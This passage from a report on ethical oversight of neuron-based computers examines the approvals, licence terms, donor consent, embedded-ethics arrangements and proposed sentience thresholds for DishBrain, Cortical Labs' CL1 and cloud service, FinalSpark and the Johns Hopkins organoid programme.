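| CL1, purchased | Depends on place and use (stated by the company) | Whichever bodies local rules name (stated by the company) | Nothing found | Cortical Labs can end the licence (documented) | Licence terms still apply, with no duty to report (documented) |
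| Cortical Cloud | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Cortical Labs monitors the neurons' health (stated by the company) |
| Singapore rack | Expansion beyond 20 units (stated by the company) | An unnamed regulator (stated by the company) | Nothing found | The expansion (stated by the company) | Nothing found |
| FinalSpark | None, because the cells were commercial lines (stated by the company) | FinalSpark chose among users' proposals (stated by the company) | The proposals (stated by the company) | Access to the platform (stated by the company) | Continuous recording of the organoids (stated by the company) |
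| Brainoware and the Johns Hopkins organoids | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### DishBrain: a committee for the mice and a contract for the human cells

Kagan and colleagues cite approval number E/1876/2019/M from Animal Ethics Committee B of the Alfred Research Alliance. Staff at Monash University bred the mice, and a carrier took the pregnant animals to the Alfred hospital's research precinct, where staff killed them. Animal ethics committees examine steps like these. Kagan and colleagues do not report in their ethics statement what the committee asked or whether it set conditions.

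For the human neurons, the team says it followed Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. It names no committee that approved the work, though one may have reviewed it. The ethics statement cites a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the terms on which one institution supplies biological material to another. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne supplied both stem cell lines this way. It could have withheld the cells or restricted their use, so someone outside the company had a say. But these contracts usually cover ownership, safety and passing the material on to others, and the paper does not reproduce the terms.

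Some of the human cells came from neither line. For cultures grown by the faster NGN2 route, the team mixed every 100,000 neurons with 25,000 human astrocytes, a type of glia, from the supplier ScienceCell. These were primary cells, taken directly from human tissue. The ethics statement names the mice and the stem cells but not the astrocytes. This omission is probably normal, since laboratories routinely buy such cells, but it means readers cannot tell from the paper where a fifth of the cells in those cultures came from, beyond the supplier.

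Nobody appears to have considered the neurons' own interests before the experiment. Afterwards, the company's scientists tested for criticality, a proposed sign of consciousness in which a network's activity sits on the boundary between order and chaos. Kagan said in a 2023 New Atlas interview, *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, that cultures connected to the game showed criticality very strongly. He concluded that it is not a marker of consciousness, and that complex systems behave this way when they receive structured information.

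He may be right, but the argument depends on the assumption that the cultures were not conscious. When a network shows a proposed sign of consciousness, either the sign is unreliable or the network deserves a closer look. Other evidence about DishBrain, such as its lack of a thalamus, suggests that the sign is unreliable. The company had a commercial interest in the answer, and although an independent reviewer might well have agreed, they would have wanted to see the case made.

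Kagan also told New Atlas that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". That is a reason not to write fixed limits into law, but it is a weak argument against review, because committees approve experiments on mice without a settled theory of what mice experience. Kagan suggested that if cultures in the far future had some awareness, testing on them could still be worthwhile if it led to a cure for dementia. Animal committees weigh harms against benefits in the same way, and a body outside the team did this for DishBrain's mice.

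### What does Cortical Labs require of buyers?

Some reports of the CL1's launch suggested that buyers would need permission. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reported that buyers needed ethical approval, a condition that seems to have applied to new cell lines. Live Science wrote that each unit needs suitable laboratory facilities, and ChannelLife wrote that the machine would be available to advanced laboratories able to cultivate cells.

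CL1 owners need a laboratory mostly for the practical reason that they grow their own neurons, but working in one also brings some rules. According to Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*, Cortical Labs works in a Physical Containment Level 2 laboratory, which is a biosafety grade. Biosafety rules protect staff and the surroundings from the cells, but do not protect the cells themselves.

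In its launch statement, which Refractor quotes, the company was vague about ethical approval. It said there were "numerous regulatory approvals required, based on location and specific use cases", and that the bodies involved might include health agencies, bioethics committees and government departments. It pointed buyers to whatever rules applied where they lived and did not claim to have a review process of its own.

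Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement* takes the same approach. Buyers may use the CL1 only for research and education, and only for "exploring intelligence in biological cells". The agreement forbids "unlawful or unethical purposes", such as autonomous weapons. Buyers must comply with the law and with ethical standards, including standards for laboratory safety and the "ethical treatment of biological materials". If they break any term, the company can end the licence, and they must stop using the machine. The agreement does not require buyers to show that a committee has approved their work.

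TechRadar's report and the licence are compatible if the approval concerns only new cell lines. On that reading, the condition protects the donor and adds little to the usual rules for laboratories that take cells from volunteers.

The phrase "ethical treatment of biological materials" is the only one in the licence that could protect the neurons. Scientists would probably take it to mean obtaining and disposing of cells properly. Someone worried about sentience could argue that it also covers how a program stimulates the neurons. But the licence does not define the phrase, and any dispute would go to private arbitration in Melbourne.

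Enforcement is also difficult. Buyers own their data and do not have to report what they are doing. Cortical Labs reserves the right to collect anonymised usage data for "improvement and research purposes". It could cut off a customer whose experiments it found cruel, but it might never hear about them.

A licence that relies on local law is only as strict as that law, and Britain and the United States have almost no rules about the neurons for a private buyer to follow.

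The restriction to research and education could matter more than the ethics clauses. On its website, Cortical Labs also suggests uses from customer service to security. Anyone selling such a service would presumably need different terms, and the company could require independent review before granting them. I found no evidence that it does.

The licence also doesn't require a new review when a culture changes. Refractor reports that the company is adding more cell types to its cultures in search of a "Minimal Viable Brain", the fewest biological components that can process information and respond flexibly to a changing environment. In 2023 Kagan also hoped eventually to keep cultures working for five to ten years, compared with the CL1's present limit of six months. If both efforts succeed, an approval granted for today's machine would be of little use in judging its successors.

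Cortical Labs' investors could have asked for an outside review, but there is no public sign that any did, and private money does not trigger the reviews that public funders require. *Brain Farming*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls for pre-emptive action on this technology, reports that the company had raised another $10 million in venture capital by April 2023 from investors including In-Q-Tel, the venture arm of the CIA. It criticises the company for commercialising immediately while others were still debating whether the research was ethical. That is a little unfair, since the company's scientists were also writing papers with ethicists by then.

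Monash University announced military funding for developing DishBrain, and Kagan confirmed to New Atlas that his company was collaborating on the project with Monash and the University of Melbourne. One would most expect a research ethics committee to be involved in a university project with government funding, but no source found shows whether one was.

### Does a cloud user face any review?

An independent programmer who rents time on living neurons faces no documented review. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* invites developers to sign up and run code on the neurons from a web browser. It lists no ethical conditions, though some could appear at sign-up. The company promises to monitor the neurons' health and performance continuously, but presents this as a way of keeping the service available. The CL1 licence also applies to anyone "accessing" the system, which may include cloud users. If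 it does, those users promise to behave ethically, but nobody has to check in advance.

Openness is part of the company's aim. Kagan told New Atlas that people had asked whether the neurons could play music, help test for epilepsy or mine Bitcoin. He said the company supported some of these ideas more than others but wanted people to be able to investigate even the odd ones. By the launch, he was telling Refractor that anyone could use the machines from home.

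FinalSpark's Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) state in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* that ethical approval "was not required" under local legislation and institutional requirements, because they used only commercially available, established cell lines. All five worked for the company, so this is its own reading of the Swiss rules. It follows the usual practice of judging cells by their origin.

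FinalSpark chooses its academic users. In 2023, 36 groups proposed projects and the company selected eight. Jordan and colleagues do not give its selection criteria, but elsewhere in the paper they report that 32 groups had asked for access and the company had room for only seven. Lack of equipment therefore explains at least some of the refusals. The company could also refuse groups on ethical grounds, but there is no evidence that it has.

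In one demonstration on the Neuroplatform, the team added dopamine to the fluid around an organoid, locked inside a chemical "cage" that kept it inactive. A program stimulated the organoid, recorded its response and released the dopamine with 800-millisecond flashes of ultraviolet light. The loop ran for five hours and took 13 lines of code. The organoid fired more often by the end, though Jordan and colleagues rightly say that a single experiment cannot show that the training caused this. A reviewer who had approved the organoid would not have learned about the dopamine, and a user could add such a loop in an afternoon.

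Reviewing FinalSpark's work would have been manageable. The company tested more than 1,000 organoids over four years, but it accepted only eight outside projects in 2023. A committee could have read the eight proposals and asked what signals each group planned to use.

Follow-up review would be easier than in most animal research because the system records the organoids around the clock. It had stored more than 20 billion electrical pulses by the time the paper appeared. Cameras help detect dying tissue, and software alerts staff when the fluid overflows or bubbles form. These checks protect the tissue and the equipment, but a reviewer could also use the recordings to look for worrying changes, if scientists could agree on which changes are worrying. The research groups share the database of recordings but keep their programs private, so an outsider could see how an organoid responded but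 not why the user had stimulated it.

Academic users may face review at their own institutions. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026) describes experiments that University of Bristol researchers ran remotely on FinalSpark's organoids in Switzerland. A robotic arm slid a touch sensor over raised Braille letters, software turned the readings into electrical pulses, and a conventional program identified each letter from the organoids' responses. The university could have sent the project to an ethics committee, but British tissue law would not have required it. The sources found for this report don't show whether it did.

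A committee could usefully have asked whether a simpler method would do. One organoid gave 61 per cent accuracy across the 26 letters, and three together gave 83 per cent. With clean signals, a program that read the letters directly from the electrical pulses, without an organoid, did almost as well, at 82 per cent. The organoids did have an advantage when the team corrupted the signals, so the experiment was not pointless.

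The committee would also have found little to worry about in the stimulation. The experiment was open-loop, with no rewards or penalties. Liu and colleagues used pulses whose positive and negative phases cancelled out, which reduces damage to tissue and electrodes. This is a technical safeguard, but concern for the cells' interests can call for the same precautions in practice.

### The Singapore rack

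The partners had made the Singapore site's growth subject to regulatory approval, yet its first 20 units were running by August. The approval probably applies only to the expansion, since *Melbourne biotech launches cloud service powered by living neurons* (2026) links it to a larger, purpose-built data centre. Otherwise, the partners must already have had whatever they needed for the smaller site. The article does not say which regulator would decide or on what grounds.

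If size triggers the approval, that would suit a regulator worried about electricity, fire or waste. But the company might need no new permission to join a few of the cultures together, which would matter much more to a regulator concerned with whether the cultures have experiences.

The rack stands at a medical school, and a professor of neuroscience supervises the cell culture, so some institutional review is more likely than it would be at a commercial data centre. However, the university may have treated the neurons as ordinary cell culture, and no evidence was found that an ethics committee considered the project. If DayOne moves the machines to one of its own buildings as planned, a university committee may no longer have authority over them.

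### Brainoware and the Johns Hopkins organoids

The academic projects are more likely than the companies to have been reviewed by a committee, because American universities have stem cell oversight committees or review boards that can handle such work. The scope of any such review is less certain. For Brainoware, a university committee might have examined the source of the cells, the laboratory's safety or the whole experiment, and a record of approval alone would not show which.

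The Johns Hopkins programme would have been easier to review in advance because it announced its aims early. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* proposed giving organoids information and feedback, and asked how far they would be able to "adapt and memorize, i.e., learn". A committee that received a plan like this would have known that the researchers intended to train the tissue for as long as it took, and could have asked for a further review before each new stage of training. It is not established whether any committee did so. The programme worked with ethicists, but that is different from review by a committee with the power to refuse.

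Both projects also used organoids, which a university reviewer might have been more likely to question than a flat culture. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023) notes that discussions of experiments on brain tissue focus overwhelmingly on human cells, and mostly on organoids.

### Did the donors agree to this?

It is unclear whether any donor agreed to have their cells used for computing, because none of the published accounts of these systems reproduces a consent form. The papers and company statements do show where many of the cells came from, so it is possible to judge what the donors probably knew.

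Both of DishBrain's stem cell lines began with foreskin tissue from newborn boys, so any permission must have come from a parent. Kagan and colleagues describe how scientists made and checked the lines but not what the parents agreed to. One line started as cells from ATCC, a large cell bank. For the other, RM3.5, researchers had reprogrammed the skin cells into stem cells, and others had added a gene that makes the cells glow green, before the line reached the DishBrain team. The parents therefore almost certainly gave the tissue before anyone planned to teach neurons grown from it to play Pong.

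The CL1 appears to use different donors. Refractor reports that Cortical Labs grows its stem cells from blood samples, and the University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing* says that volunteers donated the stem cells. "Volunteers" suggests that the donors knew they were contributing to research, but not necessarily to a product that customers would rent by the week. Kagan told New Atlas that the company can make cells from a consenting donor, though he was discussing personalised medicine. Cortical Labs could easily tell new donors exactly what the machine does and ask them to consent to that use.

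According to Jordan and colleagues, FinalSpark's neural stem cells came from an induced pluripotent line that it bought from Thermo Fisher, a laboratory supplier. In their ethics statement, they explain why the company needed no approval but do not discuss the donor. A company that buys a line from a catalogue has no contact with the donor and usually no way to find out who it was. Without naming the donor, the supplier may be able to say what the original consent form permitted, which would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

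Many donors of such lines probably gave broad consent, agreeing to future studies that nobody had yet planned. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that broad consent is common in the field and that participants at the Asilomar meeting debated whether it was the right approach. Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* contrasts it with the practice of laboratories that collect cells directly and explain the specific study to the donor.

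Broad consent covers some uses of a neuron-based computer better than others. A university team that trains neurons to study epilepsy is doing research, which the usual wording covers even if the donor never imagined an electrode chip. Selling the machine to that team is a commercial activity, but donors may have been told that companies could profit from their cells. Using neurons to detect credit card fraud is not research, so a form that permits future research would not clearly permit it, even if the form also mentioned profit. The CL1 licence limits buyers to research and education, which helps keep the machine within what donors plausibly agreed to. If Cortical Labs drops that limit for commercial customers, it will need to check the original forms again.

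WellBeing International also notes that donors may not expect anyone to connect their cells to a computer. It compares them to Henrietta Lacks, whose tumour cells, taken in 1951, became one of the most widely used lines in medicine without her family's knowledge or payment. The comparison goes too far if the donors signed a broad consent form, because Lacks never consented to research on her cells. The DishBrain donors are closer to her position in that they were newborns when someone else made the decision, and they have probably never heard about it.

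Some scientists would reply that they could not ask donors about every new use. Laboratories around the world use the same cell lines for thousands of experiments, and many of the donors are untraceable. It is reasonable not to contact the donors of old lines, but harder to justify leaving computing off the consent forms for new ones, since adding it would take a sentence or two.

Some people involved in oversight want to improve these forms. The Asilomar Conference treated donor consent as one of its four main ethical questions. Henry Greely, one of the organisers, puts better consent standards and the welfare of research animals ahead of fears that organoids feel pain, according to The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* calls for guidance on good consent practice that both private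 companies and universities can use. Such guidance could reach companies that no committee oversees, if they chose to follow it.

Donor consent, however thorough, does not address the neurons' own interests. Donors can decide whether scientists may use their cells, and perhaps whether anyone may profit from them. But if a culture made from those cells could suffer, the donor's permission would not make the suffering acceptable, just as a farmer's permission does not settle what researchers may do to his cow.

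## What does the embedded-ethics approach do, and does it amount to review?

Embedded ethics places ethicists inside a research team, where they can raise problems while the scientists are still planning experiments. The organoid-intelligence programme at Johns Hopkins chose this method to address concerns about consciousness and cell donors. Embedded ethics does not amount to review, because the ethicists can advise the team but cannot stop its work. Embedded ethicists may notice things that a committee would miss, but published accounts of the programme describe no experiment that changed on their advice. Cortical Labs has a looser arrangement, in which its chief scientific officer writes papers with outside bioethicists.

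### What the 2023 proposals asked for

The programme set out its plans in two papers published on the same day in February 2023, a year after an online workshop. The longer one, *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), proposes to enlarge brain organoids from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million, connect them to sensors and to one another, and train them with feedback. It also proposes that expert ethicists join the research team from the start, and identify and analyse problems as the work goes on. Its co-authors include Kagan of Cortical Labs and Kahn, who had co-chaired the neuroethics subcommittee for the strategic plan of the NIH's brain research initiative.

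The questions for the ethicists include whether organoids could feel pain or suffer, even in a rudimentary way, and what would count as a sign of consciousness when neuroscientists have not agreed on the criteria. Other questions are about the donors, such as whether an organoid reveals anything about the person whose cells it came from, whether researchers must tell donors about discoveries that matter to their health, and whether donors keep any rights after the donation.

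The group also expects to face what it calls the Greely dilemma, after Henry Greely. Scientists use organoids partly because many experiments on living human brains would be wrong. But the more closely an organoid resembles a human brain, the more the same objection applies to it. Smirnova and colleagues write that they aim to recreate only functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness. They may still face the dilemma, since learning and cognition are among the things that make people worry.

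They acknowledge that embedded ethics has "no inherent mechanisms for seeking, identifying, or incorporating public values". To address this, they propose that researchers describe a specific application, ethicists analyse it, and members of the public with varied moral views evaluate it. The public's views then go back to the researchers and ethicists. The public participants would include people whom the research could especially affect, such as neurodiversity advocates, since the researchers hope to study autism.

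The group has a good reason for not leaving this to ethicists. People's attitudes to organoids may depend less on whether the tissue can feel than on what they think a human being is. Someone who believes that making human-like entities in a laboratory offends human dignity will not be reassured that the entities feel no pain. Research on other subjects found that people with strong moral convictions often reject policies that merely reduce harm.

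Smirnova and colleagues also hope that public dialogue will correct misunderstandings, prevent adverse reactions and increase the field's impact. These aims are in tension with giving the public a real say, because the public might conclude that some applications should not go ahead. Smirnova and colleagues do not explain what would happen then.

In the shorter paper, *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (2023), Hartung, Smirnova and 41 co-authors call on scientists to explore organoid computing and address its ethical problems at the same time. They say that researchers must watch for any possibility that organoids could develop aspects of consciousness, and "mitigate and safeguard against this". They also mention the donor's personal rights and interests, and want "stringent, ongoing discussions" that involve everyone with a stake in the research and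 take account of public values.

Taken literally, the promise to safeguard against consciousness is stronger than most existing rules, since it suggests that the signatories would change or abandon an experiment that seemed likely to produce consciousness. But they set up no body to judge when an experiment had reached that point, and the only procedure they describe is discussion. Eight of them declared patents, shares, jobs or consulting work with companies in or near the field. Two of the three people who drafted the text, Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova, consulted for AxoSim, a company that licenses Hartung's patent on making brain organoids and pays him royalties. Declaring such interests is good practice, and having them does not make the promise insincere, but some of the people who promised to watch for consciousness would lose money if concern about it stopped the work.

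### Where the method came from

Smirnova and colleagues took the method from AI research, where McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2020) had proposed it in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*. A fuller proposal, *Embedded ethics*, applies it to medical AI. Under that proposal, ethicists should anticipate problems as well as respond to them, and should have regular formal or informal exchanges with the technical staff. Some people also use the term "embedded ethics" for philosophers who teach in computer science courses, and others for attempts to program ethical principles into an algorithm.

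*Embedded Ethics in Practice*, a guide for health AI projects, describes the daily routine. Trained ethicists or social scientists attend the team's regular meetings and, where possible, work in the same place. They learn how the technology works and which procedures the team takes for granted, then move back and forth between the published ethical debates and the developers' particular problem. According to the guide, this makes teams more sensitive to new concerns and stops ethics from becoming an afterthought. This claim is about awareness, which is easier to achieve than getting a team to change its plans.

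Smirnova and colleagues call embedded ethics a standard approach. This overstates how established it is, because the paper they cite for it was less than three years old, and *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still counts it among the newer methods. It does have precedents. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, had a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of its work, and the Center for Neurotechnology kept an ethics team within its research for ten years.

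The embedded-ethics approach lost some of its support when it moved from medical AI to neural organoids. An ethicist on a medical AI project can talk to the patients and doctors who will have to live with the product, but an ethicist on an organoid project cannot interview the neurons. In many countries, medical software must also satisfy a regulator before doctors can rely on it, so the embedded ethicist adds to outside control, which neuron-based computers often lack.

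Alena Buyx, a co-author of the 2020 proposal, did not expect embedded ethics to be enough on its own, even in AI. In the Technical University of Munich interview *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, she said that it would not suddenly make AI ethical, and that this would ultimately take laws, codes of conduct and possibly state incentives.

### An ethicist at the laboratory meeting

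Hartung told Spichak in 2026 that an ethicist sits in on all of his laboratory's meetings so that the team can discuss problems of privacy or consciousness before they arise. This is the 2023 proposal in its simplest form, but the proposal also included the public as a third party. Spichak does not mention the public or describe any advice the ethicist has given.

In the same article, Hartung said that the experiments were still "so far away" from being "relevant material for ethicists". He seems to mean that today's organoids are too simple to raise serious questions about consciousness, which is a defensible view. But the remark is too sweeping if applied to ethics in general. His own group listed questions about donors' privacy and their right to know about health findings, and these apply to even the smallest organoid if researchers can trace its cells to a person.

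The remark is also hard to reconcile with the group's 2023 view that it was critical to consider the ethics from the onset. But a scientist who thinks a problem is distant may still want someone involved who would notice it approaching. It is harder to say who decides when the problem has arrived. Hartung leads the laboratory and has already said in public that the work has not reached that point. An ethicist who disagreed would have to persuade him, and the arrangement includes no committee to appeal to.

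### Cortical Labs and its co-authors

Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark are both working with bioethicists, but gives no details. The published record of Cortical Labs' collaboration is mainly joint papers. After the 2022 commentary on blindsight and DishBrain, Kagan was lead author of a 2023 paper on the opportunities and challenges of synthetic biological intelligence. His co-authors were Christopher Gyngell, Tamra Lysaght, Victor Cole, Tsutomu Sawai and Julian Savulescu, most of whom work on bioethics.

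Cortical Labs announced the paper in the press release *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, in which Savulescu warns that people have not adequately dealt with what counts as conscious. Lysaght points out that a biological computer could show human-like intelligence without having moral status. She draws on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. Gyngell notes that the cell lines used in medical research come mostly from people of European ancestry, which can hide side effects linked to other people's genes. He would like future drug tests to use more diverse cells.

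These are serious points, and the company raised the moral question openly, in the headline of its release. But the release is also publicity. In it, Kagan predicts that biological intelligences will be about as energy-efficient as the human brain, which no one has come close to demonstrating with a neuron-based computer.

Lysaght called the paper a "starting framework". It appeared well before the CL1 went on sale, so it could have influenced how the company dealt with customers. The CL1 licence asks for the ethical treatment of biological materials, but it lacks what was most needed, a definition of that phrase and a requirement that someone check.

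The co-authors' employers also had links to the company's work. Gyngell and Savulescu held posts at the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, which had supplied DishBrain's human stem cell lines. Lysaght, Cole and Savulescu held posts at a bioethics centre in the medical school of the National University of Singapore, which later hosted the company's rack. Both institutions are large, and there is no sign that either connection affected what anyone wrote. But members of a review committee would normally have to declare such connections, and some might have to step aside.

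Writing a paper together is different from review. Co-authors choose their subject and agree on every sentence, so Kagan had a say in all of the ethical conclusions. Reviewers must approve or reject a specific request that someone else wrote.

### The Asia Pacific working group

The 2026 consensus paper by Ishida and colleagues came from a broader collaboration of the same kind. A core group met for two days at the National University of Singapore in November 2024, and a wider network of specialists helped write the paper. Its 30 authors include Kagan, Savulescu and Sawai, and Cortical Labs is the only company among their affiliations.

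The group makes eight recommendations to researchers, funders, ethics committees, journals and policymakers, who do not have to follow them. It wants ethical debate to rest on scientific evidence, to anticipate future problems, and to compare organoids with animals, AI systems and other brain tissue. It also asks for clearer consent standards, attention to possible consciousness, better regulation, less hype, and more cooperation between disciplines and cultures. The group plans to update its advice, but laboratories cannot submit projects to it for a decision.

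Some of the advice would be useful to a body that could make decisions. For research that might involve a morally significant organoid, the group gives four conditions of proportionality:

- the aim must be important;
- the method must be relevant to it;
- the method must be the most favourable option available;
- the means must not be excessive for the goal.

A committee could put these to Cortical Labs about a planned use of the CL1, and fraud detection would have trouble with the third.

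However, the group says its decision not to deal extensively with organoids joined to computers is "not a shortcoming". Settling the basic principles first makes sense for a philosophical project, and the group's subject was organoids, while Cortical Labs uses flat cultures. It makes less sense as a way of overseeing a product. The CL1 went on sale after the group met and more than a year before the paper came out in April 2026.

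The omission is convenient for Kagan, but it would be unfair to assume he asked for it. The group mentions such systems several times, sometimes with concern. It says that researchers who connect organoids to computers should take particular care over access consciousness, the ability to use information in reasoning and decisions. It also warns that any experience in a hybrid system might be very unlike ours and therefore hard to evaluate, and that nobody knows who would be liable if an organoid joined to an AI system caused harm. These warnings would have been a good basis for a section on neuron-based computers.

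Ishida and colleagues also suggest measuring traits linked to consciousness as cultures become more complex, a safeguard Kagan has promoted. This would give an ethicist firmer evidence than intuition. But as the company's dismissal of criticality showed, measurement can protect a culture only if someone outside the company decides in advance what a positive result would mean.

### A small circle

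The same people appear throughout this work. Kagan co-wrote the 2023 framework, the consensus paper and both 2023 papers from the Johns Hopkins programme. Karl Friston, his co-author on DishBrain, was one of the two peer reviewers of the longer Johns Hopkins paper. Frederic Gilbert signed the Baltimore Declaration and has written about organoid ethics with Kagan and with Harris. None of this is improper in a young field with few specialists.

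The overlap becomes a problem when someone needs an independent opinion. For example, Michael Barros, Kagan, Hartung and Smirnova edited a collection of five journal articles, so the company and the Johns Hopkins programme were working together. In one article, *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung and others review the ethical, legal and social questions and call for active governance. In another, FinalSpark describes its Neuroplatform and declares that it did not need ethical approval. In their introduction, *Intersection between the biological and digital* (Barros, Kagan and colleagues, 2025), the editors call ethical considerations "paramount" and praise the Neuroplatform, but they do not discuss that declaration.

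Adding more ethicists with close ties to the field would not solve this. Ordinary committees handle it by including people with no stake in the subject, and the Warnock committee asked for many lay members in the oversight of embryo research for the same reason.

### Does it answer the five questions?

Embedded ethics does well on some of the five questions for judging oversight and badly on others.

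The head of the laboratory decides whether to have an embedded ethicist, and nothing about the project, such as the size of the culture or the source of the cells, makes one compulsory. One advantage is that the ethicist arrives before the tissue does anything worrying. But the teams that most need an ethicist may be the least likely to invite one, and a team can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

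The reviewers, if they can be called that, are the research team's colleagues. They understand the work better than most committee members would, but they may share the team's hopes for it. The proposals do not specify who should pay them or whether they should answer to anyone outside the project.

An embedded ethicist who attends every meeting has unusually good evidence, because they hear about failed experiments, half-formed plans and odd recordings that would never appear in an application form. However, the proposals give the ethicist no right to demand a further test or an outside opinion.

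Embedded ethicists can put real pressure on a laboratory by arguing, declining to put their names on a paper, or resigning. A resignation would embarrass a laboratory that advertises its ethics, but the ethicists have no power to stop an experiment.

Embedded ethics is most useful after the work has begun, when many committees lose touch with a project. Hartung thinks a biocomputer able to learn might need several years of training. The cell culture could change a great deal in that time. An ethicist at the project's meetings would hear about such changes as they happened, and about any new training signal, such as FinalSpark's dopamine.

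Without set stopping points or a power to refuse, embedded ethics falls short of staged review and is better described as continuous advice.

### Can advice be enough?

The best argument for embedded ethics is that a good adviser may prevent more harm than a committee with a veto, because an experiment is easier to change while it is still being planned. An ethicist at the DishBrain planning meetings could have asked whether the penalty for a miss had to be a burst of random pulses at twice the voltage, or whether a silent pause would do. The team later tested silence for scientific reasons, and the cultures improved less. It might therefore have had a good case for keeping the pulses, but it would have had to make that case to someone before the experiment.

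Scientists may hide doubts from a committee that can close their project but share them with an embedded ethicist who works alongside them and helps them think. Giving the ethicist a veto could end that openness.

The main reply is that advice works better when someone else holds a veto. Committees can also get a lot done by asking for changes, but researchers have a strong reason to agree because the committee can withhold approval. Without such a committee, a team can easily accept the suggestions that are easy to follow and decline the rest. An ethicist who spends years with the same team may also stop suggesting changes it is sure to decline.

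The method would also be hard to extend to companies that sell access. If Cortical Labs invited an ethicist to all its meetings, that person would hear about new hardware and new cell types, but not about what each customer of the Cortical Cloud planned to do to the neurons. Embedded ethics works for a laboratory whose members meet, but the industry is moving towards remote users who never do.

The two approaches can work together. A university could let the embedded ethicist refer a project to an outside committee, with the work on hold until the committee replied. The ethicist would still learn about projects early, and the committee would make any unpopular decision. Scientists might become more guarded, though probably less so than if the ethicist could stop the work alone. Funders could make this arrangement a condition of a grant. The ethical conditions, if any, that the US National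 Science Foundation attached to its organoid computing grants are unconfirmed.

No evidence has come to light that embedded ethics has changed an experiment on a neuron-based computer. The 2023 proposals came too early to report any, and Spichak's article contains no example. This is only weak evidence that the approach has failed, because researchers can drop a plan after a conversation and leave no record. The ethicist at Johns Hopkins may also have found nothing to object to in organoids this simple. A laboratory could easily show whether an ethicist had changed its experiments by keeping a dated list of the ethicist's concerns and its response to each, and publishing the list with its results.

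## Which thresholds for stricter review have been proposed, and would any have been met?

Ethicists have proposed several thresholds for stricter review of human neuron cultures, and no existing neuron-based computer clearly meets any of the precisely defined ones. A DishBrain culture would have met a looser threshold based on goal-directed behaviour, but so would some very simple systems. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting suggested a threshold combining size, complexity and function, but nobody has yet proposed numerical values for it.

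### A fetal benchmark

One of the earliest detailed schemes appeared more than two years before the DishBrain paper. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, sort brain organoids into three groups and attach rules to each:

- **Organoids that could not plausibly be conscious**, such as those less developed than a fetal brain at 20 weeks. Existing rules for stem cells and donated tissue are enough.
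- **Organoids that might be conscious**, from the equivalent of 20 weeks onwards. Researchers must show that the benefits justify the possible harm and that non-sentient material would not do. They must use as few organoids as they can, with as little capacity for suffering as the work allows, and avoid severe long-term suffering unless the purpose is critically important.
- **Organoids that might develop advanced cognitive abilities**, such as mature ones that can interact with their surroundings. Researchers must also screen them for these abilities and meet any needs that come with them, such as stimulation or even company.

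The 20-week threshold is deliberately cautious. Some estimates put the onset of consciousness at about 25 weeks of gestation and the start of pain perception at about 30, but Koplin and Savulescu think the uncertainty is too great to rule out sentience at 20. They would prefer to test brain function directly, and propose fetal development as a rough substitute until a reliable test exists. The systematic review *Organoids* found that several research groups also favour a standard consciousness test, often the perturbational complexity index that doctors use on unresponsive patients.

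Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week benchmark is hard to apply to a neuron-based computer because it refers to structural resemblance to a fetal brain, and a flat sheet of neurons has no equivalent stage. A CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, or about 26 weeks, so its culture could be older than 20 weeks, but age alone would not meet the benchmark. Organoids do have an equivalent stage, but according to Ishida and colleagues, they never develop past parts of an early prenatal brain.

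DishBrain also fits awkwardly into the third group. Koplin and Savulescu thought that organoids were unlikely to develop sophisticated abilities without some way to sense and act, and they named robotic bodies as one development that might change this. DishBrain gave neurons a simple way to do both, which should prompt screening, but the culture was nowhere near mature enough for screening to be worthwhile.

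### Birch's sentience candidates

Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce sentience. Given that disagreement, Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes sentience a realistic enough possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore it. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

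To apply this to organoids, Birch (2024) sets out five positions that he thinks everyone should take seriously in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* The most restrictive ties sentience to brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most generous allows that the midbrain, or a structure that does a similar job in an insect, may be enough. The midbrain is the top of the brainstem, which links the brain to the spinal cord and regulates sleep and waking. Supporters of all five positions can accept that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is no longer sentient. Some think the midbrain itself produces experience, while others think the brainstem enables the cortex to do so.

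Birch bases his "brainstem rule" on this agreement. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or grows connections into, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent would also count. An organoid without a brainstem could still qualify on other evidence.

He suggests two possible responses to a sentience candidate. One is a ban, temporary or indefinite, on making that type of organoid. The other is ethical review like that used for animal research. In Britain, that would mean a licence and a review board that weighs harms against benefits and asks whether a simpler organoid would do.

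None of the systems in use has a brainstem, but it is less clear whether any meets the clause about artificial equivalents. The owner of a CL1 could write a program that alternates stimulation with rest and adjusts the pulses to hold the network at a chosen level of activity. Birch warns about artificial systems that coordinate cortical tissue in this way, but he gives no test for distinguishing them from ordinary stimulation programs. In principle, a software update could turn a culture into a sentience candidate long after a committee had approved the cells.

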